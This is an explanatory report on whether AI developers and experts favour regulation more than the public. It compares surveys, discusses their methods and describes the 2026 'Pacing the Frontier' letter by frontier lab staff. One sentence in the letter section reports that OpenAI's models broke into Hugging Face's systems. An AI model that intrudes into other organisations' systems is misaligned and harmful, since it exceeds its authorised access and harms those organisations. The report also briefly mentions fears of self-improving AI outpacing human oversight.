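# AI developers' support for regulation, the divided debate over AI risk, and the limits of expert self-assessment

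## Who counts as a developer, an expert and an outsider, and what it means to favour regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing software. Until recently, few laws mentioned it by name. Lawmakers' interest rose sharply after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that US state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 14 of which became law that year. It also reports that the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act, a general law on developing, selling and using AI, in 2024.

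Some people who build AI, including company heads, staff researchers and university professors, have joined calls for rules. It is hard to establish whether developers as a group want regulation more than the general public does, partly because "developer", "expert", "concern" and "regulation" each cover several things. Two surveys can seem to conflict only because researchers asked different people about different things.

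### The people behind the word "developer"

Most readers probably take "AI developer" to mean the technical staff of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These staff see systems before the public does, and many own a share of the company. Their executives usually own more of it and also speak for it, so an executive's call for regulation is both a personal opinion and a corporate position. Academic AI researchers publish papers and teach, and many never train a large model. Safety researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing harm. They work in labs, universities and charities, and many presumably chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. A software engineer at a bank who uses an AI tool to write code is a developer in the everyday sense but does not help make the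 model.

"Practitioner" is the wider term for anyone whose work is to research, build or maintain AI systems, in a company, a university or government. It does not cover the bank's engineer. In policy writing, "developer" often means a firm, not a person. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) mean organisations when they report, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that experts assign much of the responsibility for AI risks to "general-purpose AI developers".

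"Expert" is looser still, and in practice means anyone who met a research team's entry rule. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* defined experts as people in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had spoken or published at one of 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading technical meeting, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited a well-built panel of 339 experts for repeated forecasting surveys. More than half of them (187) were economists or policy specialists, who study AI's effects and mostly do not build it. Only 20 of the panel's industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia.

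Insiders, unlike outsiders, take part in developing the technology they judge, but the difference is one of degree. A professor who designs training methods is closer to the technology than an economist who models its effect on wages, and the economist is closer than a town councillor. An outsider may also be highly skilled at something relevant. Murphy and colleagues included 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects, few of whom are likely to have built an AI model.

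People who publish are the easiest to survey because their email addresses appear on their papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Lists of authors miss most executives, lab engineers who never publish, and nearly everyone who only uses AI. There are so few safety researchers that a single recruiting channel can supply most of a sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) drew most of its safety researchers from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Findings about "AI researchers" are therefore mostly about academics, and they apply to frontier lab staff only if the two groups think alike.

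### Forecast, worry, benefit judgement and policy preference

Suppose the right people have answered. They may still have answered any of four different questions.

A forecast states how likely something is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, which writers on the subject call existential risk. A worry reflects how much something troubles a person, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They asked separately for an overall judgement of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. They also asked about policy preferences, such as whether companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available text or image.

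Survey questions about "concern" tend to mix how likely respondents think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be. Grace and colleagues gave researchers eleven scenarios, such as the spread of false information, and asked how much concern each deserved. They acknowledge that a high rating could mean the respondent thought the scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that they cannot tell which from their data.

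A question that allows only one worry identifies a researcher's main worry but doesn't measure how strong any of their worries are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation, because it is already a problem. This is one reason very few researchers may name existential risk as their main worry even when the typical probability they give it isn't tiny.

The four answers can differ widely without contradicting each other. Lena, an invented respondent, trains language models at a university. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, which she regards as low. She values AI's benefits at 100 units and the damage from a catastrophe at 3,000, so her expected loss is 1% of 3,000, or 30. That leaves a net benefit of 70, so she favours AI. She also supports a proposal for strict rules that would reduce the benefits by a tenth and halve the risk, because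 benefits of 90 and an expected loss of 15 would raise the net benefit to 75. When asked what worries her most, she names her students' habit of trusting whatever a chatbot tells them, since she thinks about that every week and about catastrophe perhaps twice a year. In four surveys, she would look like an optimist about catastrophe, an enthusiast for AI, a supporter of tough regulation and a critic of careless use.

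Policy preferences draw on views about government as well as views about AI, so a person can just as coherently think catastrophe fairly likely and oppose the same rules, believing that they would not lower the risk or would give the state too much power. Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern among elected local officials in the United States. Democrats and Republicans had broadly similar expectations of what AI would do, but differed much more over what government should do about it.

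A person's estimate of the probability of harm from AI depends partly on how they expect the world to respond. Someone who says "2%" may mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous but governments will step in. Saeri and colleagues therefore asked for two sets of estimates, one assuming that organisations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards and one assuming that they adopt pragmatic ones. Most surveys leave the assumption unstated, so a low forecast in one of them is weak evidence that the respondent thinks rules are unnecessary.

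### What favouring regulation can mean

Oversight is any arrangement by which someone other than the developer can inspect, limit or stop the development or use of an AI system. The main forms differ a good deal in how much they demand:

- Transparency duties oblige a company to publish or hand over information, such as its safety plans or test results.
- Incident reporting obliges it to tell an authority when something has gone wrong.
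- Audits give an independent party access to check the company's systems or its claims about them.
- Licensing forbids certain work until a regulator has granted permission.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm its systems cause, usually after the event and through the courts.
- A moratorium halts a class of development for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition.
- Tools to slow development, for example a register of the largest computing centres, give governments the means to apply a brake later without applying it now.

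Someone who wants incident reporting and someone who wants a moratorium can both truthfully agree that "AI should be regulated". Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about that general statement and then about fifteen specific federal policies. Support ranged from 80% for stricter data privacy rules to 24% for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), which is hardly AI regulation. No one could have predicted that range from the responses to the general statement.

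Other survey questions relate to regulation but don't directly measure support for it. Two thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that the makers of an AI system should be responsible for what it does once it is in use. They may have meant that makers should be legally liable, or only that they are morally responsible. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes probably the most common practical objection to slowing down, that rivals would carry on, so a preference for slower progress in that survey falls short of support for a moratorium.

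### How to read a survey of experts

Before looking at any percentage it helps to know whom the researchers wrote to and how many replied.

| Survey | Group contacted | Number contacted | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Authors of AI-related papers on the online repository arXiv, 2020–2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 analysed | 4% |
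| Pew Research Center, August–October 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% |

In each case more than four out of five people did not answer. A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong, but it distorts the result when willingness to answer is related to opinion. This is the simplest kind of selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joins, stays or answers rather than from any effect of membership. Suppose a team writes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are deeply worried about AI and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the team receives 60 worried answers and 80 unworried ones, and would report that 43% of researchers are deeply worried when the true figure is 20%. If both groups had replied at 10%, the sample would have been smaller but the estimate would have been correct.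 Selection also affects who works in AI, since people who find it thrilling are more likely to take jobs in the field and people who come to dread it are more likely to leave.

Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited to their panel and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The team then weighted the answers so that each group counted roughly in proportion to its share of the invitations, and the overall results hardly changed. Weighting adjusts each group's share of the answers, but it cannot show whether the lab employees who responded think like those who did not.

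People sometimes decline surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions that Grace and colleagues had sent, judged that many took an existential-risk perspective, and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, responds to this sort of criticism in its *FAQ*. It notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Its most persuasive check concerns respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, yet they gave the same median probability of existential catastrophe as everyone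 else. This makes it hard to believe that alarmed volunteers produced the headline figure, but it doesn't show whether the figure is a good forecast.

By contrast, nothing kept enthusiasts from being overrepresented in the audience of a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% on the question from which the event's was adapted. Selection very likely explains much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

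The wording of a question can also change survey answers, which is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that informed guesses are better than unspoken ones. Both points seem right, which suggests treating such numbers as a record of what researchers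 believe, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

Sometimes the framing problem comes from how answers are reported rather than how respondents understood the question. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid paths for AI and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match. They first presented the average answer for the rapid path, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would enter the same number as someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will, even though their beliefs are quite different. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, revised its report after criticism, as a reader acknowledged in a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

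A survey can accurately record experts' probabilities even if those probabilities are unreliable. The usual test of reliability is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 40 events, about four of them should occur. If twelve occur, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, because a person who knows that a tenth of such events usually happen could write "10%" every time without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for making that distinction.

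Calibration can only be measured over many events, and human extinction can happen only once. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their averages as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Murphy and colleagues try to address this problem by mixing questions about distant decades with questions that will be answered within months, and by rewarding accuracy on those they can check. If some panel members are consistently better at short-run forecasts, their long-run forecasts may deserve more weight, though this assumes that skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to predicting unprecedented events.

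## How far practitioners and the public agree about regulating AI

In surveys, most AI experts and most members of the public fear that regulation will be too weak, and on some questions the public is stricter than the experts. These results give little support to the common account that the people who build AI want it regulated while the public is divided. Experts and the public differ far more over how much good AI will do than over regulation.

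### Pew's paired surveys

Pew Research Center asked both groups many of the same questions in 2024, so its surveys are the best general test of the claim. In August it surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts were the 1,013 conference authors and speakers described earlier. Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten of the public and 56% of the experts chose "not far enough".

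RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 58% of the public chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". (It says the question was about what the government had already done, but Pew asked what people feared it would do.) The experts' share for "too far" is less certain. Pew's chapter on the subject, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), lists 21% of experts and 16% of the public as unsure. These two figures have probably been swapped, because with 16% unsure, the public's answers would add up to only 95%. Between 23% and 28% of experts feared too much regulation, depending on which figure is right. The experts were therefore about as keen as the public on firmer rules, and perhaps slightly more afraid of excessive ones.

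Most experts (53%) and most of the public (62%) had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Most of both groups (55% and 59%) also had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector, though the two groups held similar views of the government. One university expert told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all", but still thought regulation very important.

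On benefits the two groups hardly resemble each other:

| Pew's question, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
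| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so these shares depend on who replied. Among the male experts, 63% expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. If half of the respondents had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still almost three times the public's 17%, so the surplus of men in the sample can't account for the gap.

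Experts shared some of the public's concerns about AI. Seven in ten experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. They differed most over AI eliminating jobs, which greatly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

### Technology workers, professors and programmers

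An older pair of surveys fits the common account better. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, had the polling firm Harris survey 2,050 adults in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. MITRE (2023) reports that 82% of them agreed with regulating AI to ensure adequate consumer protection, as did 91% of 200 "tech experts" in a separate survey. The experts were also more likely than the public to believe that AI was safe and secure (66% compared with 48%).

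If the 200 experts were a random sample, the margin of error on their 91% would be about four points, so a nine-point gap would probably be real. But the gap would be between the public and technology enthusiasts. The experts qualified by working in the technology field, following its news, attending its conferences and belonging to its associations. A network administrator who had never worked on a machine-learning model could have met all of these conditions. The statement was also easy to accept because it mentioned a benefit and no drawbacks.

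Computer science professors are closer to the development of AI, though many of them work on other things. In July and August 2023, the news outlet Axios, the polling company Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 213 professors at 65 leading US departments. Axios' *Experts favor new U.S. agency to govern AI* reports that when asked who should regulate AI, 37% chose a new federal agency, 22% a global organisation or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. It also reports that one in six thought AI "shouldn't or can't" be regulated. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* splits that group into 14% who said that AI cannot be regulated and 3% who said that it should not be. Some of the 14% may well have wanted rules if they had thought rules would work. The survey shows that professors favoured regulation,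 but nobody put the same options to the public, so it doesn't show whether professors favoured regulation more than other people did.

Programmers in general had a different view five years earlier. In 2018 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked who was primarily responsible for considering the consequences of AI. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reports that 47.8% named the people creating it, 27.9% a government or other regulatory body, 16.6% prominent industry leaders and 7.7% nobody. (The article opens by saying that three quarters named the creators, which its own figures contradict.) Respondents could give only one answer, so anyone who believed in both professional responsibility and law had to choose between them. Few of the roughly 100,000 respondents are likely to have built AI systems. The survey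 is mainly of historical interest, as evidence that programmers tended to see AI's effects as a matter for the profession before chatbots reached the public.

### Regulation now and regulation eventually

Surveys that count only published AI researchers as experts give the claim less support. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 researchers from leading AI venues and 825 US adults the same questions about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive or feel, so that there is something it is like to be one. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while the researchers split almost evenly, with 41% in favour and 40% against. Yet 78% of researchers rejected the statement that governments should never regulate these systems, compared with 70% of the public.

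So the researchers were at least as opposed as the public to never having rules, but much less eager for them to start. They were also less supportive of stronger measures. Among researchers, 66% opposed a government ban, compared with 41% of the public, and 31% of the public supported one. Dreksler and colleagues also found that 68% of researchers and 85% of the public agreed that developers should begin putting safeguards in place now.

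These results may not apply to AI in general. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, so it's reasonable for researchers to see little urgency in regulating it. But the public's median was only 5%, and most of the public still wanted immediate rules. This suggests that the two groups differ partly in how much evidence of a problem they want before supporting a law.

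A smaller survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern for more ordinary risks. It compared 120 authors at the three main machine-learning conferences with 400 registered US voters. The voters rated 18 risks, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation, as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They were also more inclined to slow or pause AI development, while experts were more inclined to maintain or accelerate it. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 authors emailed took part, so the expert results are fragile.

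By late 2026, AI researchers may have moved closer to the public on the pace of AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In polls that year, a similar or somewhat higher share of the American public said AI was moving too fast, although that is a weaker position than wanting someone to slow it.

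The direct comparisons on regulation give no consistent winner:

| Survey | Position | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2022 | Regulate AI to protect consumers | 91% | 82% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | More worried that regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Regulate AI with subjective experience immediately | 41% | 66% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Reject the idea of never regulating it | 78% | 70% |

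Experts come out ahead on broad statements of principle, and the public comes out ahead when the question is about acting now.

### What is known about frontier lab staff

No published survey seems to have asked frontier lab staff, other experts and the public the same question about government regulation, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence.

The nearest substitute is a small survey from the spring of 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 specialists in labs, universities and civil society. They rated 50 statements about what leading labs should do, such as admitting outside auditors or testing models for dangerous capabilities, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In this sample, lab staff favoured safety measures most, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people from civil society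 and 1.16 for academics.

This finding has several limits. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement. Their test of the overall averages pooled everyone's ratings and treated one person's fifty answers as if they came from fifty people, so it overstates how certain the difference is. They also chose respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so these lab employees are unlike the typical engineer at their labs. The statements were about company practice, and someone can think that labs should hire auditors but still oppose a law requiring them to.

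*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. Almost all favoured measures based on transparency, but they split over regulatory "red lines", limits that developers may not cross. Such a small sample shows the range of opinion better than its distribution, though the same near-agreement on disclosure and disagreement on prohibition seem plausible for the wider profession.

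Open letters don't show how many AI developers support regulation. More than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but a list of signatories doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed and how many never saw the statement. A survey would show this, and AIWI, an organisation that studies how people inside AI companies raise concerns, has invited employees of six frontier developers to take one and plans to publish a report. The survey covers how staff experience and disclose risks, so it may reveal little about which laws they want.

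### What most Americans agree on

The second half of the common account, that the public is divided, has less support than the first. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. When the centre asked again in June and July, 68% said too little and still 8% too much, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rise is within the margin of error. Majorities of both parties' supporters said too little in both rounds, as did 63% of people who used AI heavily.

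Americans who were more hopeful about AI were less likely to support regulation. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Experts as a group seem not to follow that pattern. In Pew's surveys, they were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a good outcome, but just as likely to worry about weak regulation. This suggests that practitioners want more regulation than their optimism would lead one to expect, which is a more defensible claim than the original one. The evidence is thin, however, because the two organisations asked different questions two years apart, and only 7% of Annenberg's respondents, fewer than a hundred people, expected a very positive effect.

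Other pollsters found similar majorities with different wording. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, 89% wanted AI companies to have independent third parties review their most powerful models, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk (Verasight, 2026, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*). In a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for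 the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

People outside the United States also favor regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents chose between packages of policies whose features varied at random. This design lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice, and it is harder to answer without thinking than a list of attractive statements. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. The strength of these preferences varied by country and by what AI was used for.

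### Where the public splits

People agree less about who should regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News gave voters a list of possible regulators in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. State governments, Congress and the president together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share, so much of the apparent division was over which part of government should act.

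Americans weakly prefer federal to state leadership on AI regulation. When Annenberg offered only those two choices in early 2026, 52% said the federal government should lead, 15% said the states should, and a third were unsure.

Still, the 28% who chose industry is far above the 3% of computer science professors who wanted to leave regulation to the private sector. The two surveys offered different options, and only the professors could choose a new agency, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with a single question: about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would give technology companies the job of managing AI's risks. This is one of the few points on which experts seem stricter than the public, perhaps because people who know the industry are less willing to let it regulate itself.

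Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust the government to regulate AI, and the more skeptical party has changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Opinions of the government's competence on AI probably depend heavily on who is in power. The same effect may explain why Annenberg found a 22-point gap between the parties in summer 2026 on whether the government had done too little, since that question also prompts people to judge the president. Few people trust AI companies on regulation either. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation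 were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought their main purpose was to benefit the companies.

Most of the public thinks AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults held this view, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63%, 19% and 2% in February, with 16% unsure. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the range reflects wording more than changes in opinion. Most people want AI to slow down, but that does not mean most want it to stop, as the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* shows.

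The choice between safety standards and a ban is the clearest case of wording shaping the answer. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, questioned 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When offered only a ban or no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. Someone could therefore report either that most Americans want to prohibit more powerful AI or that only a fifth do, depending on which of the last two results they quoted.

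The institute's wording favoured its own position in some respects. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control, so anyone who rejected it had to give up protection from both. The option for no regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity. Other questions asked people whether they agreed with statements that would be awkward to reject. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever their content, and this one left out what a switch would cost and how it would work. The institute also recruited from online panels of volunteers, whereas Annenberg, AP-NORC and Pew start from random samples.

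These weaknesses affect the size of the majorities more than their existence. When Annenberg asked a neutral question, 68% favoured more government action, and the institute's own figures for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The institute also tested its method by varying the alternative to a ban on local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Many voters who pick a ban seem to be rejecting the absence of rules.

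The public is most evenly split on international cooperation. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats took one side and six in ten Republicans took the other. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating standards with allies, 55% were in favour and 26% were against. The difference may be due to the word "allies" and the option to say they were unsure.

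### A divided set of public voices

Public debate can look evenly divided when the population isn't, because broadcasters, editors and legislators who hold hearings like to hear from both sides. According to Annenberg's summer figures, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI and 8% thought it had done too much. A programme that invited one guest from each side would give the two views equal time. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, found in its own survey that Americans differed mostly in how strongly they held their opinions.

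People who argue about AI in public do disagree deeply, and about more than regulation. Some warn of extinction. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the labs were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". The argument behind such warnings is that AI able to design its own successors could improve faster than people can check it, and that competition discourages any lab from waiting until the checks are ready.

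Critics who focus on AI's present harms think speculation about a distant catastrophe does damage. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that it draws attention away from biased decisions, false information and other harms that people already suffer. Ordinary respondents don't seem to feel they must choose between the two concerns. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, both voters and experts rated existential outcomes as less likely than economic and ethical harms but more damaging if they occurred.

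Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that AI is an exceptional kind of danger. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a capable model changes little until organisations learn to use it, which takes decades and so gives society time to adapt. They favour making institutions more resilient over imposing drastic controls on who may develop AI.

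The best-known advocate of fast development is President Trump, who told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix). He argues that if the United States slows down, China will gain the advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the same reason for his resistance to the slowdown that leaders of frontier labs had called for.

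These positions don't divide neatly into support for regulation and opposition to it. *Nature*'s editors and people who fear extinction both want binding rules, though for different dangers, and Trump said in the same remarks that the country could put guardrails in place. The positions don't separate insiders from outsiders either. Coxon built frontier models, and Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who study AI, yet they disagree about whether AI is an emergency. Companies competing with Chinese developers, meanwhile, have reason to welcome Trump's case for speed.

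## What AI companies and their staff ask of governments

Some people building the most powerful AI have asked governments for a way to slow its development. The largest such appeal is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement lab employees published on 28 July 2026. Their employers' record is more mixed, because companies that call for regulation in general have often opposed particular bills.

### What the Pacing the Frontier statement asks for

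Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the short open letter in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They said society might need extra time to improve security and oversight, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

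The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they did not name a law, an agency or a level of capability at which governments should act. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that they wanted only the option of a pause later. Nolan explains that a lab can't safely slow down unless it knows its rivals have slowed too. A neutral party would have to verify this and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control.

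The text is so general that people with quite different opinions could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants governments to prepare, but it gives little indication of what they want governments to do.

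Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, and that most readers would assume the first. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the organisers had made the right choice, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

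Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The two companies had sounded further apart in early June, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, while OpenAI argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace. Both positions were compatible with a request to the government. The day after the statement was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

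The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By then, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models case by case, with few published rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. At least one member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, supported the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

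### What share of staff signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, contains a copy of the list saved on the first day. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, looked up how many employees each of the main companies had on LinkedIn. Trask gave no figure for Meta, so the table uses the company's own headcount for the end of 2025.

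| Employer | Signatories on the first day | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | about 79,000 | 0.1% |

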